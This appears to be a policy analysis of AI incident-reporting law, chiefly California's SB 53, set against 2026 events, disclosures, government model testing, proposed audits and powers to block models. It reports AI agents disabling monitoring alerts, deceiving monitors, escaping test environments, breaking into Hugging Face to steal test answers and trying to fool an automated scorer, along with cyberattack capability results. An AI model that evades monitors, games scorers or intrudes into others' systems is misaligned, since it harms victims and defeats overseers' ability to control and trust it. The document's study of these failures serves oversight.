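|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company and read private data; nobody is hurt | No, on Cal OES's reading | Uncertain | Yes, with notice to the victim | Yes |
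| A model escapes a test but does not break into anyone's systems | Probably not | Probably not | Undecided | Yes, as a near miss |
| A thief takes a model's weights; nobody is hurt | No | Yes | Undecided | Probably, as a near miss |
| A model in internal use deceives its monitors | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Undecided | Probably |

There is a real example of the last event. In early October OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The exception for evaluations would be much harder to invoke here than in the Hugging Face case. Whether OpenAI had to tell Cal OES would depend on whether the agents had used deception and how much catastrophic risk their behaviour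 showed. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told Cal OES.

Even the broadest of these proposals requires a report only after an event. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies do not have to tell Cal OES when they find a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. An employee who finds such a danger can report it with legal protection, but the company can wait until an incident occurs. The summaries of internal-use risk may fill part of this gap.

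### Too many reports

The most common worry about a wider reporting duty is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. California's working group recommended a narrow list of reportable incidents in 2025 for this reason. There was also no agreed alternative at the time. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents but notes that experts had not agreed on a definition by July of that year.

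OpenAI's alleged total gives a rough idea of the numbers. If five developers each lost control of agents 80 times in a year, Cal OES would get 400 reports, or about eight a week, which a small specialist team could read. There could be far more near misses. If each of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test counted separately, a single test could produce more than 400 reports in a few days. A near-miss rule would need to specify which failures matter, such as any unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control, and let developers group related events.

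Another solution is to require reports of serious incidents and invite reports of less serious ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, drawing on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. California's system is poorly suited to voluntary reports of near misses because its form must include a question about why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and near misses usually don't qualify.

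Different recipients also need different information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body, stresses getting timely, actionable information to the right people. A company under attack needs to know within hours which of its systems an agent has entered, while legislators need to know whether such attacks are becoming more common and can wait a few months for a reliable count. A report to Cal OES after 15 days comes too late for the victim. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass individual reports on to legislators, but the act guarantees legislators only the annual digest.

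### Candour and legal risk

A company that reports a failure gives prosecutors and plaintiffs evidence they can use against it. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's own October disclosure about agents disabling monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed, and some may advise their clients to publish less.

A legal duty to report partly deals with this problem, because hiding a reportable incident would break the law. But the duty works badly when the company decides what is reportable, since a cautious lawyer can read a vague clause narrowly. SB 53's reporting section offers no protection in return for candour. It exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not stop the Attorney General from using them.

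This is the reason for GovAI's safe harbours. American aviation has long had a similar arrangement, under which pilots who promptly report an accidental breach of the rules to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty. The risk is that a reckless company could escape the consequences of a failure by reporting it. A narrow safe harbour could reduce that risk by preventing the state from using the report itself as evidence but letting it prove the same facts from other records. It could also exclude incidents that the company had ignored or concealed.

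### Whether Cal OES could use more reports

LawAI notes that the consequences of reports to Cal OES are unclear. Ziosi and her co-authors say early choices, including how to triage incident information, will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

More reports would help little if nobody at the agency could tell an important near miss from a routine one. GovAI's proposals for investigations and follow-up would require still more expertise, and possibly a different agency. But the lack of expertise is a weak reason to keep the present definition. Legislators could phase in a wider reporting duty as the agency hired staff, starting with break-ins at other organisations, which are fairly easy to recognise.

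### What Cal OES has received

The number of incident reports Cal OES has received is not public. The agency's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027, according to the act's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack. If Cal OES has reviewed only one or two incidents by then, it may struggle to say much about them without identifying the company involved.

If the first summary contains no incidents, that will not mean that few occurred in 2026. Cal OES's own reading would exclude the Hugging Face breach, and probably most of the incidents that OpenAI allegedly described to state investigators.

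California had not changed its definition by early December 2026. In November, the expert panel that Governor Newsom convened recommended that the state expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The panel also proposed cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

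The shorter deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI announced its role within about a day of discovering it, well before either deadline. Without a wider definition, a shorter deadline would only give companies less time to report the few incidents that already qualify.

The New York and Illinois laws could miss similar failures when they take effect in January, because they share much of California's text. New York's regulator could fix this by issuing a rule, but California needs a bill. Legislators could introduce one from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on "full incident reporting".

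## How information about AI risks reached policymakers

There is no public account of a government acting in 2026 on an incident report filed under SB 53. Governments nevertheless took several steps on AI risk that year, so at least some of their information came from elsewhere. It could reach them by five routes:

- a law required a developer to disclose it;
- a developer disclosed it voluntarily, in public or in a private briefing;
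- a government body, such as CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested a model;
- someone harmed by a model reported it;
- a journalist or whistleblower revealed it.

These routes overlap. A government body can usually test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, and the law may require a company to publish a system card that it would have published anyway. What a disclosure rule added therefore depends on whether officials would have had the same facts without it.

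### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version of Claude Mythos Preview might damage the company's internal systems. Staff then began using the model widely on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it six weeks later, on 7 April.

The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), described some of the thousands of security flaws that the model had found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Maintainers had already fixed both. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that would later prove what it had known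 without helping attackers in the meantime. It gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software, but did not release the model to the public.

An Anthropic official told Nextgov/FCW that the company had briefed senior people across the US government before any outside release, including staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks (*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026).

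Anthropic gave these briefings during a dispute with the government, when another company might have told it less. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the White House had told agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the dispute had made Mythos a "hot potato" for Trump officials.

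### Whether SB 53 required any of it

The system card is the only public document in this case that SB 53 may have required. The act exempts development and evaluation work, but Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to scan their own software, which looks more like ordinary use.

Anthropic had not previously published a system card for a model it was keeping off general sale, so SB 53 may have influenced its decision to publish this one. The company's stated reason is that it wanted to document the model and learn from it while developing the next ones. Anthropic had also published system cards for its major models long before the law.

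The card, at more than 240 pages, also contains far more than the act requires. The act would have entitled California to a summary of any assessment of catastrophic cyberattacks, but not to descriptions of individual flaws or of how the model found them.

Anthropic concluded in its assessment under the Responsible Scaling Policy that catastrophic risks remained low. That assessment covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. The hacking results were in a separate section, so an official who read only the overall conclusion could have missed why Anthropic withheld the model.

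SB 53's confidential summaries were normally due every three months, which was probably too slow to help, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after six weeks of internal use. Even if Cal OES received a summary in time, the act did not provide for passing it to the Treasury or CISA.

### What government testers found

The best public check on Anthropic's claims is the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

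AISI also tested the model on carrying out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made it an easy target. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second simulation, which centred on systems that control physical equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through first.

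These results support Anthropic's main claim but also limit it. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, was among those who warned that early claims risked overstating the immediate threat, according to The Record. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence, notes another sceptical argument, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is a better reason to stay calm than to put off preparing, because a second model with similar skills means more people may soon be able to use those skills.

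AISI could tell how unusual the model was because it had tracked AI hacking skills since 2023. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that these skills were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

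American agencies had uneven access to the model. CAISI was reportedly testing it in April, though its findings are unclear. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a risk. But CISA, among the first to be briefed, still did not have the model two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### How financial and security officials responded

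On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of America's largest banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed the meeting and its purpose in a television interview. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major lenders the same week.

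AISI had not yet published its evaluation when Bessent and Powell met the banks. The two officials were probably relying on what Anthropic had said, and perhaps on tests by federal agencies. None of Anthropic's published examples concerned a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser flaw that would let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

British officials cited test results in their warnings about AI. In an open letter on 15 April, *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that AI models were becoming capable of work that had previously needed rare expertise. According to The Record, they cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, linked to the same evaluation in a letter to operators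 of essential services and told them to follow official advice on the threat.

In the Mythos case, the best-documented way that evidence led to action was through outside testing. Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government bodies, and ministers and a regulator then cited the British testers' findings. Disclosure law had no visible role in this process.

### The executive order of June 2026

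President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to strengthen their cyber defences, set up a clearinghouse that finds and fixes software flaws with voluntary help from industry, and develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

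The order gives a general reason, the "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI, and does not name a model, a developer, a test result or a state law. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not name a model or developer either.

The link between the order and Mythos comes from reporters. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the model prompted the administration to speed up policy work it had already begun. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, led that work and had discussed Mythos with Amodei in April. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* reports that officials drafted the order because they had become more aware of the risks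 from models such as Mythos.

The order probably reflects the evidence about Mythos, although it does not cite any. It deals almost entirely with cybersecurity, and its plan to give selected partners early access so that they can fix flaws resembles Project Glasswing. By the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

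That evidence did not settle how strict the order should be. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some people in industry wanted to cut that to 14, according to a lobbying firm's analysis, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks then secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary, while others pushed to make it mandatory. The two sides disagreed about what the government should do with the warnings, and another system card would probably not have resolved that disagreement.

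The order does not require developers to tell the government anything. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) writes that the order's framework may build on CAISI's existing tests, which also depend on voluntary agreements. In July, Lehane wrote that officials were testing models before finishing the framework, and that developers needed a more consistent process.

Ten days after the order, the government did use compulsion. In an export-control directive, it told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers began to get access back on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that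 the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the government learned of the problem from its own tests, from Anthropic or from someone else.

### How officials investigated the summer incidents

Anthropic warned officials about Mythos Preview before the public knew what it could do. Hugging Face announced the July attack against it before the developer whose agents were responsible knew of their involvement.

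California's legislators held their hearing on 10 August, 20 days after OpenAI admitted its role. The most useful thing they learned, from a Cal OES official's testimony, was that their own law had not required OpenAI to report the attack. With only about three weeks left in its session, the legislature did not change the definition of an incident. Governor Newsom's office answered critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", Mission Local reported.

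Legislators also wanted to know whether OpenAI had ignored warnings, and voluntary disclosure did little to answer that. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour, and they published a detailed account in late August. But the company limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode said this left unanswered what OpenAI had known and when.

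Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI asking for key records and got little in response. A company has no legal duty to answer such a letter unless a committee backs it with a subpoena.

The state's investigation produced much more information. According to Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint, this included OpenAI's account of dozens of losses of control that the public had not heard about. This case does not exactly match any of the five routes, because the company gave the information to officials enforcing the law, but no disclosure rule had required it to come forward. An attack that the victim had already made public prompted the investigation.

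Politicians drew different lessons from the attack. In 2024, eight California members of Congress had urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling the risks it addressed "hypothetical". After the attack, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna blamed the attack on reinforcement learning and argued for a federal institute to regulate it. Senator Wiener thought the attack showed he had been right, and in September he and other lawmakers called for slower development at frontier companies.

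### What lawmakers relied on

The table lists the main policy steps and the evidence behind them. "Not established" means that the sponsors' reasons are unclear. They may still have cited evidence in committee papers or speeches.

| Policy step | Evidence behind it | Route | Did a disclosure rule compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's amendment to the RAISE Act, agreed December 2025 | California's text; other evidence not established | None documented | Not under SB 53, which had not taken effect |
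| Treasury and Federal Reserve meeting with banks, 7 April | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Probably Anthropic's briefings and announcement | Probably not |
| British ministers' letter, 15 April | AISI's evaluation | Government testing, with access from Anthropic | No |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | None cited; reporters point to Mythos Preview | Probably voluntary disclosure and government testing | None known |
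| Export-control directive, 12 June | A national security concern, without specific details | Unknown | Unknown |
| Illinois's SB 315, signed 6 July | California's and New York's texts; other evidence not established | None documented | Not established |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July | Not established; sponsors credited the states' work | None documented | Not established |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed 9 September | Not established | None documented | Not established |
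| California's lawsuit against OpenAI, 16 November | The Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's answers to investigators and its October disclosure | Victim's report, state investigation, voluntary disclosure | No, for the attack itself, on Cal OES's reading |
| Recommendations by Newsom's expert panel, November | Dozens of escapes from test environments; fears about AI building AI | Largely voluntary disclosure, victims and the press, as far as the public record shows | Not for the Hugging Face attack; unknown for the rest |

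Where sponsors' reasons for a step are unclear, the dates rule out some explanations. The Illinois House passed SB 315 on 27 May, seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but before the public knew about the summer's incidents. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, but the bill revised a draft from June, so the attack cannot explain why they started work on it, though it may have helped the bill's prospects.

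California's confidential reports are also an unlikely source for other states' laws, because SB 53 has no provision for sending them to legislators in Illinois or New York. Those legislators could read the published frameworks and system cards.

### Which routes worked

Officials got their earliest warning about Mythos Preview from its developer's voluntary disclosures, which were unusually detailed. But the company chose what to reveal and to whom, as OpenAI did when it set limits for METR and Redwood. Government tests partly corrected for this because AISI could tell ministers how far to trust a developer's claim, though it could test only what the developer let it see.

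Hugging Face had a strong reason to report the attack quickly and didn't need OpenAI's permission. Other victims may never notice a break-in or find out who was behind it. Journalists exposed one such case, the hijacking of the German website.

Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September over safety. These warnings may have influenced politicians, but they were mostly opinions about the risk rather than new facts about a particular model. No employee is publicly known to have used SB 53's whistleblower protections to report a danger to the Attorney General, though such a report could have stayed confidential.

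Required disclosure is the hardest route to assess because much of it is secret. For example, OpenAI notified European authorities about Hugging Face, which the law may not have required, and there is no public sign that they acted in response.

### New facts, a text to copy and a staffed agency

Ziosi and her co-authors wrote in November 2026 that SB 53 aims to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. They did not claim that it had already done so, but they did write that the law had "already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois". That influence does not by itself show that SB 53 had produced such evidence, because a law can influence later policy in at least three ways, and only one of them involves learning anything about AI.

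Disclosure laws can inform policymakers by giving them new facts about a risk, but there is little sign of this so far. As examples of hypothetical risks that have become real, Ziosi and her co-authors cite models that exploited unknown software flaws and models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The first example matches what Anthropic voluntarily disclosed about Mythos Preview, and the second matches the Hugging Face attack, which Cal OES considered outside SB 53's reporting duty. California might still have learned something important from the confidential summaries, and the state's first annual digest of incidents could add to the record.

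SB 53 has had much more influence as a template for legislation in New York and Illinois and for the failed Utah bill. Lehane credited California with the core disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent checks. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) treats the three laws, together with the executive order, as a foundation for a federal law.

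Copying another state's law saves legislators time and makes compliance easier, but it is not evidence that they learned from that law's results. Hochul had negotiated her amendment by 19 December 2025, nearly two weeks before SB 53 took effect. New York also copied California's narrow definition of an incident before anyone had seen how it worked in practice.

A disclosure law can also help a state build a staff that understands the subject and knows whom to call. When the Hugging Face attack became public, California's legislators could question an official at Cal OES about it. This is useful, but California is only starting to build expertise, while AISI had been building harder tests for three years when Mythos Preview arrived. The executive order may also do more for federal expertise than SB 53 has, since it requires a classified testing programme and more hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

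Ziosi and her co-authors also write that California's experiment can offer federal policymakers evidence about how to govern frontier AI, which is different from evidence about the AI itself. The record supports this claim better, because federal legislators could learn from the August hearing how much a narrow reporting duty can miss, though the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had introduced a broader one more than two weeks earlier.

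## Whether audits and powers to block a model can supply what disclosure lacks

Outsiders could not settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex because only OpenAI had the tests behind its claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. An evaluator with a right to those results could have told the public whether the company's judgement was reasonable. If the judgement was unreasonable, somebody would still have needed the authority to act. By late 2026 Illinois and California had passed laws on outside checks, and members of Congress had introduced bills that would also let officials block a model.

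### What an outside evaluator can add

People use "audit" to mean two rather different things. A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its safety framework promised, while a risk assessment checks whether doing so was enough. A company with a vague framework can easily pass a compliance audit. OpenAI's framework, for example, relies on a "holistic judgment", so an auditor could confirm that OpenAI had made one without learning whether it was good.

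In its June proposal, Anthropic asked for risk assessments. An evaluator would read unredacted documents, examine the models, and publish an opinion on how rigorous the company's reasoning was. The evaluator could not reveal trade secrets or national security matters, but could generally publish anything else, including complaints about the company's behavior during the review. That freedom matters because a company can hinder a review without lying, for example by answering questions late.

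An outsider may also explain the same events differently from the developer. In July OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a hacking test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later read the agents' records and concluded, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's automated scorer worked.

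The agents could already produce correct answers. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's researcher on the team, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had found a universal cheat within four hours. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. Better security around the answers would therefore not have removed their reason to attack.

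### The audit laws and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois is the only state that has required frontier developers to hire an auditor. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies this as the main difference between SB 315 and the laws in California and New York. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, so nobody yet knows how thorough the audits will be.

California has instead started by setting rules for auditors. Lehane described SB 813 as a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 as a set of registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed both in September 2026. SB 53 still does not require developers to hire an auditor, so for now the two laws mainly help companies that already want an outside audit to find a credible auditor. Lehane would have preferred federal rules, which could set consistent standards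 for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He also said that OpenAI supported independent audits in a frontier safety bill before the Massachusetts legislature.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require both jobs. Every large developer would hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, or verifier, to assess its risks. The process would work as follows:

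1. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department licenses a verifier after reviewing its independence and its proposed methods.
2. The verifier examines the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models in internal use. The developer must give it the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time.
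4. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether the plan is adequate.
5. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Officials can challenge a redaction that they think is too broad.
6. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

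Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time is useful because the developer cannot negotiate over the wording before officials read it. The under secretary could also order another assessment after a serious incident without the company's invitation.

According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported the bill's requirement for an independent organisation to judge whether a developer's safety protocols are good enough. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate of this kind. A spokesperson said the company had not endorsed the whole bill. CBS News does not list OpenAI's reservations, but the bill's emergency powers are an obvious candidate, since OpenAI's own blueprint contains nothing like them.

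Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The House sent it to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September. Trahan has since outlined a version with weaker preemption. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds interest in frontier safety bills in both parties but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

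The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary. In most places, a signatory could break that commitment and dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. One exception is California, where a large developer that wrote the commitment into its SB 53 framework would have to keep it until it changed the framework. Since the accord apparently leaves out government oversight, officials may never see what the auditors find.

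### What the Hugging Face investigators could examine

Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, many of OpenAI's proposed requirements depend on evaluation methods, measures of recursive self-improvement and certified assessors that do not yet exist, and developing them will probably take several years.

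The Hugging Face investigation is a good test of what today's evaluators can do. Two METR employees and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They worked with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps and asked for more, it invited them back and supplied 1,196 from a broader search, and they substantially revised their report. OpenAI deserves credit for widening their access, but it could have refused.

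The investigation still had considerable limits. OpenAI set its 18-day window and told the investigators that it began on the day a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository, which they had no mandate to check. The agreed scope excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after the window closed. It also excluded how the behaviour originated in training and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators could not run it. They could therefore explain in detail what the agents had done, but could say much less about whether similar agents would do it again.

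Three people could not read all this material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. METR reports that these agents made errors and poor judgements that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. Evaluators will probably face the same problem whenever many agents act at once, and they would be safer if they did not have to rely on the model under investigation.

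OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free computing credits, and the team used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

METR's work also depends on good relationships with developers, and its investigators knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, though they stand by their findings. That influence is a strong argument for giving evaluators a legal right of access.

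The table compares the investigation with the assessments that the FRONTIER Act would require.

| | METR and Redwood, August 2026 | Verifier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the review | OpenAI, by invitation | The law requires it; officials can order more |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI added, about 18 days | Framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including for internal use |
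| Access | Records that OpenAI supplied, and interviews; no use of the main model | Records, staff and systems that the verifier reasonably needs |
| Redactions | Any non-public information except the general terms | Only on listed grounds; officials can read the full report |
| Limits on access | METR chose to describe them | The verifier must describe any material limit |
| Money | No fee, but free computing credits | The developer hires the verifier, under federal conflict-of-interest rules |

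The better terms in the right-hand column would not take effect for a long time. If Congress enacted the bill in January 2027, the licensing rules would be due that summer. Developers would then have a year to hire a verifier, counted from the day the under secretary first licensed one able to take on a client. If that happened in October 2027, a developer could wait until October 2028.

The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary points out that public evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new private market, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. But governments are short of people too. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, a team of 36 is responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act.

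### Payment, lenient evaluators and company standards

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit the auditor and the developer in its compliance audits from having a financial interest in each other, and would ban payment that depends on the result. But the developer could still replace a strict auditor the following year. Anthropic suggests government funding or a common industry fund, which would make an evaluator less dependent on the company it examines. It also suggests requiring evaluators to wait after an assessment before taking certain jobs.

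Companies that choose their own evaluators could also look for whichever one asks the fewest questions, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on qualities such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high.

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat that verifiers will lose their licences. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. Fathom, an organisation that advocates this approach, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods and that government can remove those whose work proves inadequate.

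This probably works better for common failures than for catastrophes. If a hundred restaurants get food poisoning complaints each year, a careless inspector is soon noticed. A careless verifier of frontier models might look as good as a strict one for years, and developers might prefer it. Officials could help by ordering a second assessment to check the first. Assigning verifiers at random would be a stronger protection, because it takes the choice away from developers before anything has gone wrong.

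The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without this protection, a small organisation would need insurance against billions of dollars in damage, which it could hardly afford. But victims could not sue a verifier for ordinary carelessness, so its main reason to be careful would have to be the threat of losing its licence.

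Evaluators can create security risks of their own. The Hugging Face investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol's safety filters interfered with their analysis, so OpenAI gave them a version without the cyberattack filters. Someone who broke into an evaluator's systems might be able to misuse such access. Anthropic would require evaluators to have security that matches the sensitivity of what they can access.

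The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to work on company premises and limit their note-taking and copying. These rules would protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot take notes may struggle to support an unwelcome finding. The bill gives verifiers more protection, since any restrictions on them must be narrowly tailored.

Who writes the standard may matter even more than who applies it. The Next Web argues that OpenAI asked Congress to require practices that well-resourced developers already follow. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary objects that under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures.

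Officials cannot exclude the companies, which know more than anyone else about testing their own models. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks after public comment, so critics could at least see the proposed standard and object to it. The requirements would also make it harder for a company to write a framework so vague that it could not be violated. However, the bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" practices, and in such a new field most of those practices may come from the developers.

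### Who could stop a model

Anthropic's framework includes options for blocking dangerous models. A government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required documents and evaluation;
- the evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

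The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also offers legislators several ways to limit the agency. They could require it to sue rather than act alone, except in emergencies, when it could issue temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them. They could also stop it from acting on its own opinion of the risk, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and give developers a fast appeal. The proposal could therefore produce a strong or weak regulator, depending on how many of these limits legislators adopt.

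OpenAI, by contrast, opposes letting CAISI "approve or block deployments". It wants developers to be able to release models in stages and learn from their use, and it warns against making one institution the gatekeeper.

Recent events give OpenAI's caution some support. By Anthropic's account, the government gave no specific reasons when it made the company withdraw two models in June. A company already in dispute with the Pentagon might well fear that officials with a general power to block models would single it out. But officials forced the June withdrawal through export controls, without any such power. A statute that required officials to give reasons, treat developers equally and allow appeals could protect developers better than the present arrangement.

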